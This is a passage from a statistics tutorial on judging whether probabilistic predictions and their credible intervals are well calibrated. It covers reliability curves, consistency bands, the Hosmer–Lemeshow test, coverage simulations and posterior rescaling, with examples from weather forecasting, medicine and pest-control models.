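UCAR, a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere, has a training exercise in which forecasters read a single point on the curve. The event being forecast is air pressure well above normal. The reader starts at 70% on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve and then left to the vertical axis, which reads 60%. The event therefore happened 60% of the time when its forecast probability was 70%, so the forecast was too high.

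The meaning of a gap from the diagonal depends on the event being plotted. On a diagram for one event, such as rain, a point below the diagonal means that the predicted probability was too high. On a top-label diagram, it means that the model was too confident in the class it chose. If it rains on 10% of the days with a rain forecast of 0.2, the forecast is too high for rain but underconfident in the top class, dry, which was given a probability of 0.8 and occurred 90% of the time.

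The histogram shows how much data supports each part of the curve. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, compares two curves for rain six days ahead. When the forecast gave a 90% chance of more than 1 mm, that much rain fell only 60% of the time. When it gave a 90% chance of more than 20 mm, that much fell 80% of the time. The guide advises very little confidence in the second result, although it is closer to 90%, because the forecast rarely gave such a high chance of heavy rain. The first result rests on more forecasts and is better evidence of miscalibration.

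The histogram also shows whether the model gives different cases different probabilities. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* warns that forecasts bunched near the event's usual frequency add little to knowing that frequency. A wide histogram is a good sign only if the curve is close to the diagonal, because an overconfident model also has one.

### Four shapes

Most miscalibrated curves combine a wrong slope with a wrong overall level. Both appear in the equation

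log-odds of the event rate = a + b × (log-odds of the prediction),

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The table shows the event rates for four other combinations.

| Prediction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (a = 0, b = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Underconfident (a = 0, b = 2) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
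| Too high throughout (a = −0.69, b = 1) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Too low throughout (a = 0.69, b = 1) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal because its high predictions are too high and its low ones are too low. The usual cause is overfitting, in which the model fits noise in the training data. The curve for ECMWF's forecasts of unusually cold weather four days ahead has this shape. Such weather occurred 25% of the time when the forecast was 20%, and 70% of the time when the forecast was 90%.

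An underconfident model's curve is steeper than the diagonal in the middle and levels off at the ends, like an S. Averaging calibrated forecasts often produces this shape, as it did with the barometer and satellite forecasts.

A curve that lies wholly above or below the diagonal often means that the event is more or less common among the test cases than it was in the training data. Suppose half the patients in a model's training data had a disease, but only a third of the patients at the clinic using it do. The odds of disease have fallen from 1 to 1/2. If the features of sick patients have the same distribution in both places, and so do those of healthy patients, Bayes' rule halves every patient's odds. A patient with a prediction of 0.50 then has a true risk of 0.33, as shown in the third row of the table.

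Guessing the direction of the error from the event rates alone is risky. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of blocked heart arteries whose predictions were too high in a test group from Innsbruck, even though 44% of that group had the disease, compared with 31% of the patients used to develop the model. The calibration intercept, which is the shift in log-odds that corrects the predictions' overall level, was −1.04, which cuts the odds to about a third. The slope was 0.63, so the predictions were also too extreme. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

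An overconfident curve usually crosses the diagonal near the event's overall frequency, which is often far from 0.5. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time and the curve has a slope of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, crossing at 0.10. Cases predicted at 0.40 then have an event rate of 0.21, and cases predicted at 0.02 have a rate of 0.045. The first error is obvious on the diagram, but the second is only 2.5 mm on a plot 10 cm high, even though the model underestimates these risks by more than half. Someone who noticed only the first error would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates every risk.

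For this reason, Suorsa and Vehtari (2026), in *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence*, recommend a second plot that enlarges the region with most of the predictions. In their example, which uses simulated data on whether a tumour returns in each year after surgery, most predictions are below 0.25. The curve stays inside its band on both plots, but the enlarged plot is a much better check of the risks that most patients have.

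Readers can use the curve to roughly correct a forecast by eye. In the Met Office's example, an event with a forecast probability of 65% happens about 55% of the time, so a reader can treat a 65% forecast as 55%. The accuracy of the correction is limited by the data behind that part of the curve.

### Flat stretches

One possible explanation for a long flat stretch in an isotonic curve is that the model cannot tell the cases in that range apart. For example, if the event rate is 0.45 for all predictions between 0.3 and 0.6, the differences between those predictions are noise.

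The other explanation is that the event rate really falls, but isotonic regression hides the fall, as in the earlier example of the model without its x² term. A binned curve alongside can help distinguish the two explanations.

The simultaneous Clopper–Pearson band from the previous section provides a formal check for a fall in the true curve, because its limits can cross when the curve falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the crossing also gives a minimum size for the fall. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by 0.06 at some prediction, then with 95% confidence the curve drops somewhere by at least half that amount, 0.03.

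Detecting a fall in the curve by checking whether the limits cross requires a lot of data. In simulations, when the curve fell by 0.27 in the middle, the limits crossed in 14% of samples of 1,024 cases and 81% of samples of 2,048. When it fell by 0.08, they crossed in 16% of samples of 16,384 cases and 89% of samples of 32,768. If the limits do not cross in a sample of a few thousand cases, the curve may still have a modest fall.

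### Three models of cockroaches

Säilynoja and colleagues also use the cockroach data from the previous section to compare a reliability diagram with a more common check, the bar chart. They tried both checks on models of the chance of catching at least one roach:

- The intercept-only model has a single parameter, the overall chance of catching a roach, so it gives every apartment the same probability.
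- The negative binomial model is a standard regression for counts that vary widely. It predicts the number of roaches from features such as the number caught before the experiment, and this also gives a chance of catching none.
- The zero-inflated model adds a second part, which uses the same features to predict whether an apartment will have no roaches at all.

The bar chart shows how many apartments had roaches and how many did not, with the model's predicted totals on top. Both the intercept-only model and the negative binomial model passed this check. The intercept-only model matched the data exactly, although it predicts the same probability of roaches for every apartment.

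As the three-class example showed, matching totals are weak evidence of calibration. Suppose 100 of 200 apartments have roaches. A model that gives 100 apartments a probability of 0.8 and the other 100 a probability of 0.2 predicts the right total. The total would still match if every apartment with roaches were in the 0.2 group. Suorsa and Vehtari call using bar charts for yes-or-no outcomes a common mistake.

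The intercept-only model's reliability diagram was a single point on the diagonal, so the model was calibrated but did not discriminate. The negative binomial model discriminated better, but its low predicted probabilities of catching a roach were too high, which is the underconfidence mentioned earlier. The zero-inflated model corrected this and spread its predictions more widely. This combination of a good curve and a wider histogram is the best reason to prefer it.

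The negative binomial model may have performed poorly because the same two parameters must describe both the clean apartments and the badly infested ones, a constraint that the zero-inflated model removes. If the expected number of roaches is μ, the chance of catching none is (φ/(φ + μ))^φ, where a small φ means that counts vary a lot. With φ = 0.3, an apartment with an expected count of 1 has a 36% chance of at least one roach, and the expected count has to fall to 0.06 to bring that chance down to 5%.

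To find the apartments where the problem arose, Säilynoja and colleagues then plotted the gap between the isotonic curve and each prediction against the number of roaches caught before the experiment. The negative binomial model overestimated the chance of roaches in apartments that had very few at the start. After treatment, it also overestimated the chance in apartments with low to medium starting counts. Vehtari's notebook *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison* (2017, updated March 2026) has code for checking and comparing models of these data.

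### What a band can and cannot support

A curve inside its consistency band is weak evidence of calibration when there are few cases. Suppose a model gives 50 patients a risk of 0.30 and their true risk is 0.40. If the prediction were right, the number of events would usually be between 9 and 22. With a true risk of 0.40, the number still falls in that range 77% of the time, so the error usually doesn't show in the diagram. With 500 patients, the range is about 130 to 170 events, and the chance that the error doesn't show is below 1%.

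A test can miss mild miscalibration even in a large data set. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports a test on 50,000 simulated cases with counts as outcomes instead of yes-or-no events. The test clearly rejected two models with medium and large miscalibration but did not reject a model with a slope of 0.9.

With very large samples, by contrast, a point can fall outside the band even when the calibration error is small. Suppose 100,000 cases have a prediction of 0.300 and a true event rate of 0.305. The standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.0015, so the point will probably lie outside the band, although an error of half a percentage point rarely matters. Lane notes that a large enough sample inevitably leads to rejection of a theoretical distribution, because real data never match one perfectly.

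When the curve falls outside the band, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the reader still has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Medical researchers often replace the diagram with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which dates from 1980. The test divides the cases into groups by predicted probability, usually ten, and adds up

(O − E)² / (n·p(1 − p))

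over the groups. Here O is the number of events in a group, E is the number the model predicted, n is the number of cases and p is their average prediction. For held-out data and ten groups, a total above 18.3 rejects calibration at the 5% level.

The total depends heavily on the sample size. In the previous section, the model predicted 16 events among 20 patients and 13 had the event, which adds 2.8 to the total. When the model predicted 160 events among 200 patients and 130 had the event, the gap between 0.65 and 0.80 was the same, but it added 28.1. If a model's predictions are all near 0.3 and are half a percentage point too low in each of ten groups, the total will average about 11 with 10,000 cases, well below the cutoff, and about 129 with a million.

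Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It has little power in small samples, and its p-value does not show what kind of error the model makes or how large it is. Its result can also change with the choice of groups, as a binned curve can.

The study of US births from the previous section shows how much information the test discards. Dimitriadis and colleagues fitted three models of low birth weight (below 2,500 grams, which happened in 8.1% of births) with largely the same predictors, such as the mother's age, body mass index and smoking. The test rejected all three, but their simultaneous 95% bands looked very different:

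| Model | Hosmer–Lemeshow test | Simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|
| Week of gestation in four categories | Rejects | Contains the diagonal everywhere |
| Week of gestation as one continuous variable | Rejects | Limits cross between 0.1% and 2.7%; also miscalibrated above 20% |
| Four categories, but a different formula for turning scores into probabilities | Rejects | Miscalibrated below 10% |

At a prediction of 5%, the first model's band of 4.6% to 6.7% means that the true risk could be 0.4 points lower than the prediction or 1.7 points higher.

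### Showing that a model is close enough

The null hypothesis of the usual test is that the model is calibrated, so the test can never provide evidence in favour of calibration. In an inverted test, the null hypothesis is that the model is off by more than some tolerance ε at one or more predictions. Rejecting it supports the claim that the model is calibrated to within ε.

With a simultaneous band, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the whole band lies between two lines parallel to the diagonal, one ε above it and one ε below. The null hypothesis is that the true curve leaves this corridor somewhere. If it did, a band inside the corridor would miss the curve at that point, and a 95% simultaneous band misses the curve at most 5% of the time.

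The band covers all predictions at once, so the analyst can also report the smallest tolerance it supports after seeing it. In the birth weight example, that tolerance is 1.7 percentage points at a prediction of 5%. A researcher could not claim from the data that this predicted risk is right to within one point, even though the band contains the diagonal.

The inverted test is easier to pass with a larger sample, because a narrower band fits more easily inside the corridor. Consider a single group of patients, chosen in advance, with a prediction of 0.80 and a tolerance of 0.05. If 160 of 200 have the event, the observed rate matches the prediction exactly, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.74 to 0.85, too wide to fit between 0.75 and 0.85. If 320 of 400 have it, the interval is about 0.76 to 0.84, and the data support the claim that the prediction is within tolerance. A band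 for the whole curve needs far more cases. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of outcome, such as counts.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) instead builds a tolerance into the ordinary test, so that a model fails only if its error is clearly larger than the tolerance. The method is designed for checking prediction intervals, but the same rule works for event probabilities. It keeps the test from rejecting good models when samples are huge, but makes the test even easier to pass when samples are small. With a prediction of 0.80, a tolerance of 0.05 and 20 patients, any number of events from 11 to 20 passes, so an observed frequency of 0.55 is acceptable. The inverted test could never support the model with so few patients. A tolerance in the ordinary test is reasonable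 for an alarm that should not go off over trivial errors, but someone who wants to show that a model is safe to use needs the inverted test.

The inverted test assumes that the calibration curve never falls. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that, without assumptions, no test can establish that the average gap between the curve and the diagonal is small for models whose predictions vary continuously, such as logistic regression. Such a model makes each prediction about once, so a curve that zigzags rapidly around the diagonal would produce the same kind of data as a calibrated model. A curve like that is implausible for a sensible model, so the assumption is mild.

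### The region where decisions are made

The size of a gap matters less than whether it changes what people do. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 0.20, and the model's predictions are too high throughout, as in the third row of the table of shapes. The event rate reaches 0.20 only at a prediction of 0.33. Doctors who follow the model treat patients with predictions between 0.20 and 0.33, although these patients' average risk is below the threshold. At a prediction of 0.25, the event rate is 0.14, so the net benefit of treating, using the formula from the section on choosing a probability, is (0.14 − 0.20)/0.80, or about −0.07 per patient.

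At a prediction of 0.70, the event rate is 0.54. This gap is larger on the diagram, but the doctors would treat these patients anyway. If patients will see the number, both errors matter, because someone told their risk is 0.70 may make different plans from someone told it is 0.54.

A horizontal line at the decision threshold crosses the reliability curve at some predicted probability. Cases with predictions between that probability and the threshold will get the wrong treatment on average, and the histogram shows how many there are. If the credible band is wide at the threshold, the data are not enough to determine which cases are affected, however well the rest of the curve fits.

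### Groups whose errors cancel

As the marker example in the first section showed, a model with a good curve can still be wrong for whole groups of people, and these errors can lead to wrong treatment. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 0.70. Half of them have diabetes, and 400 of these 500 have the event, compared with 300 of the 500 without diabetes. In total, 700 of the 1,000 patients have the event, so the point is on the diagonal. But the risk is 0.80 for patients with diabetes and 0.60 for those without. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 0.75, they will wrongly leave those with diabetes untreated. If they lower the threshold to 0.65, they will wrongly treat those without diabetes.

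More data makes this diagram look better, because the band shrinks around a point that is already on the diagonal. The residual plot that Säilynoja and colleagues used for the cockroaches does not help either. Each residual is the height of the curve minus the prediction, and the height is 0.70 for both groups, so every residual is zero. The reader has to calculate an event rate or draw a curve for each group separately.

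*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the resulting loss in a proper score the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same calibrated prediction. Each group's true risk here is 0.10 from the average of the two, so the grouping loss is 0.10², or 0.01. The model's expected Brier score is 0.21, and a model that predicted each group's true risk would score 0.20.

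The true probabilities are unknown in practice, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide cases with similar predictions into regions by their features and measure how much the event rates differ between regions. They then correct for chance, because the event rates of two groups of 50 patients with the same true risk of 0.70 typically differ by about 0.09. They also correct for the differences that binning the predictions creates. The result is a lower bound because true probabilities can still vary within each region. They found grouping loss in modern neural networks for images and text, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

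The number of possible groups is almost unlimited, and each split leaves less data per curve. When predictions vary continuously, dividing the cases into eight equal groups makes each group's consistency band about twice as wide. So it is best to choose a few groups before looking at the outcomes, starting with those for which a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

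## Checking the credible intervals of individual predictions

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.08, with a 95% credible interval of 0.05 to 0.12. The interval is trustworthy if about 95% of intervals made in the same way contain the patient's true probability. This share is called coverage, and the band on a reliability curve does not measure it.

Measuring coverage is hard because nobody observes a true probability. Each patient has one outcome, which is either 0 or 1.

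### Why outcomes alone cannot settle the question

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 patients a probability of 0.5, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.55. In one case, every patient's true probability is 0.5. In another, half the patients have a true probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, with no visible pattern. In both cases, the outcomes look like 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the reliability curve is a point on the diagonal. But the intervals contain the true probability for every patient in the first case and for no patient in the second.

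If a recorded feature separates the two halves, the analyst can draw a curve for each group and find the event rates of 0.3 and 0.7. This fails when nobody thought to look for the pattern, or when it depends on so many features that hardly any two patients have the same combination. The outcomes would look the same even if each patient's features completely determined the outcome, so that every true probability was 0 or 1.

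Machine learning researchers call uncertainty about the probability itself epistemic, and the remaining randomness of the outcome aleatoric. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) argues that with one outcome per case, a model can estimate only the total of the two, and that separating them requires an assumption about how the data arise.

### How long a guaranteed interval must be

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) calculates how wide intervals must be to reach their stated coverage for every possible distribution of features and outcomes. This coverage requirement is fairly weak because it only has to hold on average. A 90% interval must contain the true probability for 90% of new cases, but it may fail more often for some kinds of case.

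Barber proved that intervals guaranteed to contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the data distribution, must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The theorem assumes that any exact combination of features has zero probability of recurring, as with continuous measurements. The data then cannot rule out that the features fully determine the outcome, in which case the true probability equals the outcome.

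The minimum length follows from a similar argument. Suppose every true probability is 0.5, and let f(s) be the chance that a new case's interval contains the value s. Now replace this world with a mixed one, in which half the cases have probability s and the other half 1 − s. The data look the same, so the method produces the same intervals. To reach 90% coverage in the mixed world, it needs

(f(s) + f(1 − s))/2 ≥ 0.9.

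Since f(s) is at least 0.9 for every s between 0 and 1, its average over that range is also at least 0.9. That average equals the expected length of the interval, so a 90% interval must have an expected length of at least 0.9, however many training cases there are.

The bound on average interval length is lower when events are rare. If every case has the same true probability t ≤ 0.5, and the intervals may miss a share a ≤ 0.5 of cases, the minimum average length is 1 − a/(2t) when a < t and t/(2a) otherwise.

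| True probability of every case | Minimum length, 90% interval | Minimum length, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If every patient had a risk of 0.036, a guaranteed 95% interval would be at least 0.36 long on average. With a flat prior, the interval for Sam, the heart attack patient with that risk, is 0.074 long.

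Barber also constructed a method that approaches the bound as the amount of data grows, provided the classifier it uses converges to the true probabilities. When every true probability is 0.5, the ideal version of this method assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to a random 90% of cases and an empty interval to the rest, so it has the promised coverage but is useless.

A credible interval can be much shorter because it relies on the model's strong assumptions. If a logistic regression has the right form, the typical error of its probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so four times as many cases halve it. If one assumes only that the probability doesn't change too abruptly as the features change, the error with seven features shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/9), so halving it takes 512 times as many cases.

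*PICPIs* (2026) groups cases with similar predictions and widens each group's range by a chosen margin to get an interval for the true probability. Its theorem bounds the coverage error by how much the true probabilities vary within each group, plus the share of predictions that no group covers. In the mixed world that variation is large, and one outcome per case is not enough to detect it. An explicit bound again requires assumptions, for instance that the classifier's predictions are close to the true probabilities everywhere.

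### Simulating cases with known probabilities

An analyst who invents the true probabilities can check the intervals directly:

1. Choose a true model, which fixes every case's probability.
2. Simulate the outcomes of a training sample.
3. Fit the Bayesian model and compute the interval for each test case.
4. Record whether each interval contains the true probability, and how long it is.
5. Repeat with many training samples.

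For a model with a single event rate and a uniform prior, the coverage of the credible interval can be calculated without simulation. With 20 training patients and a true rate of 0.05, the 95% credible interval contains the true rate when 0, 1 or 2 patients have the event, which happens 92.5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.30, the interval contains it when 2 to 10 patients have the event, which happens 97.5% of the time. Averaged over all true rates between 0 and 1, the coverage is exactly 95%. In general, Bayesian intervals have the stated coverage on average over the prior, but may have more or less at any particular true value.

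Sadatsafavi and Riley measured coverage in their simulations with synthetic data. They varied the number of events per predictor (2.5, 5 or 10), the number of predictors in the fitted model and in the true model (5, 10 or 30 each), and the event rate (5%, 15% or 30%). This gave 81 designs, and they simulated 1,500 training samples for each number of events per predictor. They drew the true coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, so that normal priors would have no unfair advantage. The table gives the average coverage of the 95% credible intervals.

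| Prior | 2.5 events per predictor | 5 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Jeffreys | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| Log-F (shrinkage set by the user) | 0.954 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| Bayesian ridge, normal approximation | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.932 |
| Bayesian ridge, draws from the exact posterior | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.951 |

All the averages are between 0.92 and 0.96. The lowest are from the Bayesian ridge with a normal approximation to the posterior. A nearly identical model that used draws from the exact posterior averaged about 0.95, so the approximation probably caused most of the shortfall. The gap is too large to be simulation noise, since the standard error of each average is below 0.004.

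Sadatsafavi and Riley also checked where each true probability fell in its posterior. If the posteriors are right, 10% of the true probabilities should be below the 10th percentile, 50% below the median and 90% below the 90th percentile. For the approximate ridge with 2.5 events per predictor, 13.9% were below the 10th percentile, which suggests the posteriors were too narrow. For the flat prior, only 41.5% were below the median, so the posteriors were slightly too low for most people, but this hardly affected coverage.

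These results are reassuring, but the averages hide large differences between training samples. The standard deviation of coverage across samples was between 0.06 and 0.13, because the intervals from one fitted model tend to miss their targets together. Someone with one fitted model cannot tell whether its intervals contain the target for 99% of patients or for 75%.

When a fitted model leaves out important predictors, its posterior converges to "pseudo-true" values, the predictions of the best model of the chosen form, instead of the true probabilities. Sadatsafavi and Riley therefore counted an interval as correct if it contained the pseudo-true value, which they found by fitting the candidate model to the true probabilities of the whole simulated population. In a third of their designs, the fitted model had fewer predictors than the true one.

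Checking how often the intervals contain the pseudo-true value is a reasonable way to test whether they account for a limited training sample, but it reveals little about an actual patient's risk. The first section's model gives everyone a risk of 0.30, although the true risks are 0.10 and 0.50, so the pseudo-true value is 0.30. Coverage of that value would be 100%, even though no interval contains any patient's own risk. A simulation can report coverage of both the pseudo-true and the true probabilities. The difference shows how much coverage is lost because the model is wrong, at least in the simulated setting.

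Coverage averaged over people can also hide poor coverage for some of them. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods for analysing survey answers written by language models, gives an example in which coverage is 0.99 for 90% of tasks and 0.59 for the other 10%, so the average is 0.95. For a clinical model, the 10% with low coverage might be patients with an unusual combination of features, whose risk is the hardest to estimate.

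The remedy is to fix some test points in advance and measure coverage at each one over many training sets. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* calculates that, with 2,000 repetitions, an estimate of coverage near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.005. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) uses 100 fixed points and 50 simulated data sets, and reports the average coverage, the average length, and how often a simultaneous band contains the truth at all 100 points. Fifty repetitions are enough for a rough average, but the standard error at any single point is about 0.03, so an estimated coverage of 0.88 at one point could be due to chance.

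### Simulation-based calibration

A credible interval can be wrong because the model is wrong or because the software computed the posterior badly. Simulation-based calibration checks the computation alone. It draws the truth from the model's own prior, so the model is right by construction:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the prior.
2. Use them to simulate outcomes for the training cases.
3. Fit the model and take, say, 99 independent posterior draws of one case's probability.
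4. Count how many of the draws are below the probability that the parameters from step 1 give.

If the software computed the posterior correctly, the true probability is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. After a thousand repetitions, every count from 0 to 99 should therefore be about equally common. The counts pile up at both ends if the computed posteriors are too narrow and bunch in the middle if they are too wide. The procedure needs a prior that one can draw from, so it does not work with a flat prior on the coefficients.

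*Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (Lee, Nicholls and Ryder, 2018) explains that a program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes this test. In the model with one event rate, a uniform prior and 20 patients, such a program always gives an interval of 0.025 to 0.975. True rates drawn from the prior fall inside it exactly 95% of the time, and the counts are evenly spread. Any fixed mixture of the prior and the correct posterior also passes.

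The fault appears in the coverage for particular data. The faulty interval almost always contains the true rate if 10 of the 20 patients have the event, but only 59% of the time if none or all of them do.

Lee and colleagues estimate coverage for data sets like the observed one in two ways. In the first, they simulate many data sets from the prior, record whether each one's interval contains its true parameter, and regress this yes-or-no result on a few summaries of the data set, such as its number of events. The regression then estimates the coverage at the observed summaries. In the second, they draw parameters from the approximate posterior, keep only the simulated data sets that closely resemble the real one, and weight the results to correct for drawing from the approximate posterior. Both methods worked on their simpler examples. For larger problems, the regression had to extrapolate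 too far and the weights became unstable.

We can use the same estimates to correct an interval. If the nominal 99% interval has an estimated coverage of 95% for data like these, we can report it as the 95% interval.

Refitting a model a thousand times takes a lot of computation, though the fits can run in parallel. The check is most worthwhile when the software uses a shortcut, such as a normal approximation, or when the posterior is hard to explore. It is designed to find problems like the one in Li's study of 10,000 features, where the sampler probably did not explore the whole posterior. As Lee and colleagues note, their method measures only the error from the approximation, not whether the model fits, so a logistic regression that omits an important predictor can still pass.

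### Several outcomes for the same case

A second independent outcome for each case lets us tell the worlds apart. We can't get one for a patient's death, but several people can label the same photograph, and an engineer can run the same machine twice under the same conditions.

In the coin-toss world, the two outcomes of a case agree 50% of the time. In the mixed world, a case with probability 0.7 has two events with probability 0.49 and two non-events with probability 0.09, so its outcomes agree 58% of the time. The same is true of a case with probability 0.3. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the difference between 50% and 58% is easy to see. In the fixed world, the outcomes always agree.

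More generally, among cases with an average true probability m,

P(both outcomes are events) − m² = the variance of the true probabilities.

In the mixed world the variance is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2. A posterior standard deviation of 0.03 for these cases would be far too small. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses such pairs to measure the error in a model's reported variance. It points out that ordinary calibration treats two sets of cases identically if both have a mean prediction of one half.

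*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses this idea to train a network to predict both outcomes of a case together. If the network is calibrated at predicting pairs, the dependence it predicts between the two outcomes is a calibrated measure of the spread of the true probabilities. In the mixed world, the network would raise its prediction for the second outcome from 0.50 to 0.58 after seeing an event in the first, while in the coin-toss world it would not change its prediction.

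This check can mislead when the cases share parameters. In the model with one event rate, every patient has the same true probability, so the variance of the true probability across patients is zero however wide the posterior is. The posterior variance would match the variance of the true probability only over many training samples. The check works best when most of the uncertainty is specific to each case, as with the coins that each had their own rate.

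When each case has many outcomes, credible intervals can be checked without theory. A thousand labels for one photograph give its true frequency to within about 0.03, so one can count how many of the photographs' credible intervals contain the true frequency. This check is rarely possible, because most data sets have one label per case.

### Rescaling a posterior to restore coverage

If a posterior is too narrow, one can widen it. Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, raise the probability of the data to a power ω before combining it with the prior:

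posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^ω.

This is Bayes' rule when ω = 1, while ω = 0.5 gives the data about half as much weight and widens the posterior. For example, if an analyst estimates a mean from normal data and assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, the 95% credible intervals are half as long as they should be and contain the mean only 67% of the time. Setting ω to the assumed variance divided by the true variance, which is 0.25 here, corrects the intervals.

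The true variance is usually unknown, so Syring and Martin choose ω with the bootstrap:

1. Draw perhaps 200 data sets from the original one, with replacement.
2. Compute a 95% credible region from each, using the current ω.
3. Count how many regions contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the truth.
4. Lower ω if the share is below 95% and raise it if the share is above, then go back to step 2.

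This took less than five seconds on a desktop computer for a data set of 100 cases. In their example of quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of an outcome, the rescaled intervals for the intercept had 95% coverage and an average length of 0.91 with 100 cases. Four other methods had 95% to 98% coverage and average lengths of 1.00 to 1.11.

For a classifier, adjusting ω is most natural when the data are less informative than the model assumes. In the earlier example of patients from ten hospitals, correlated outcomes made the variance 1.95 times as large, so a model that treats the patients as independent would need ω = 1/1.95, or about 0.51. The bootstrap would have to draw whole hospitals instead of single patients to capture the correlation.

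A single number ω can change the width of the posterior but not its shape. Syring and Martin show this with a model of spatial data that wrongly treats all pairs of observations as independent. With ω set to 0.015 by their algorithm, the widened posterior matched the correct one for the mean but was somewhat too wide for the variance, because the uncorrected posterior was roughly circular and the correct one was an ellipse. A classifier has the same problem with individual cases, since the ω that gives one patient's interval the right coverage may make another's too long or too short.

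Rescaling also adjusts the interval to cover the pseudo-true value. If the model omits the marker that separates risks of 0.10 and 0.50, the interval around 0.30 already contains the overall rate about 95% of the time in the bootstrap, so ω stays near 1. Rescaling corrects how the model accounts for sampling error, but it cannot make up for a missing predictor.

### Testing whether a set of probabilities could contain the truth

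With only one outcome per case, we can sometimes prove that intervals are wrong, but not that they are right. For example, if a model gives each of 10,000 patients an interval of 0.40 to 0.50 and 3,000 have the event, at least some of the intervals must be wrong, because probabilities between 0.40 and 0.50 cannot average 0.30.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, extend this reasoning to ensembles. An ensemble gives each case a set of probabilities, made up of its members' predictions and every weighted average of them. If the sets contain the true probabilities, there is a way of choosing one point from each set that gives a calibrated classifier. The weights may differ from case to case, since one member may be better for some kinds of image and another for others. The test has two stages:

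1. Train a small neural network, on separate data, to choose weights that make the combined prediction as accurate and as well calibrated as possible.
2. Redraw outcomes from the combined predictions many times, as for a consistency band, and reject if the real outcomes show a larger calibration error than 95% of the redrawn ones.

In simulations with two classes and 400 test cases, the test wrongly rejected valid sets at about its stated rate, and sometimes a little more often because the learned weights were imperfect. An earlier version, which used the same weights for every case, rejected valid sets too rarely. Jürgens and colleagues report that, with most measures of calibration error, the test never missed an invalid set, even when the true probability was within 0.05 of the set's edge. This is surprising because, near 0.5, the event rate among 400 cases has a standard error of 0.025,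 so gaps this small should often go unnoticed. The result may depend on the particular curves they simulated.

They then tested deep ensembles and two versions of Monte Carlo dropout, each with two network designs, on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving six sets of predictions per data set. On CIFAR-10, the test rejected two of the six, whether it measured calibration error with squared differences or with a measure related to log loss. On CIFAR-100, it rejected all six with squared differences but only two with the other measure. Analysts should choose the measure before seeing the results.

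For a Bayesian classifier with two classes, the two ends of each credible interval can serve as the ensemble members. A rejection then means that the intervals are too short or in the wrong place. Passing is much weaker evidence that the intervals are right, for two reasons. Very long intervals always pass, since an interval from 0 to 1 contains every probability. And a calibrated classifier need not give the true probabilities. Suppose the intervals for patients with and without the marker all run from 0.20 to 0.40. The constant prediction of 0.30 is inside every interval and is calibrated, so the intervals pass, although the true risks of 0.10 and 0.50 are both outside them.

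### Epistemic calibration

The test for sets does not look at how the posterior spreads its probability within an interval. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion that appears to. A model has epistemic calibration if, among cases with the same posterior distribution for their probability, the event rate r equals the posterior mean. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to

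E[(r − draw)²] = posterior variance,

where the average is over posterior draws of the probability. On this reading, the model's reported uncertainty should match the actual squared error of its draws, which sounds like a test of whether the intervals have the right width.

It is not such a test. Splitting the squared error into two parts, as Hoarau's own proof does, gives

E[(r − draw)²] = (r − posterior mean)² + posterior variance.

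The posterior variance appears on both sides of the criterion and cancels, leaving only the requirement that the posterior mean equal the event rate. The table shows this for some invented groups of cases.

| Event rate | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Squared error of draws | Posterior variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
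| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
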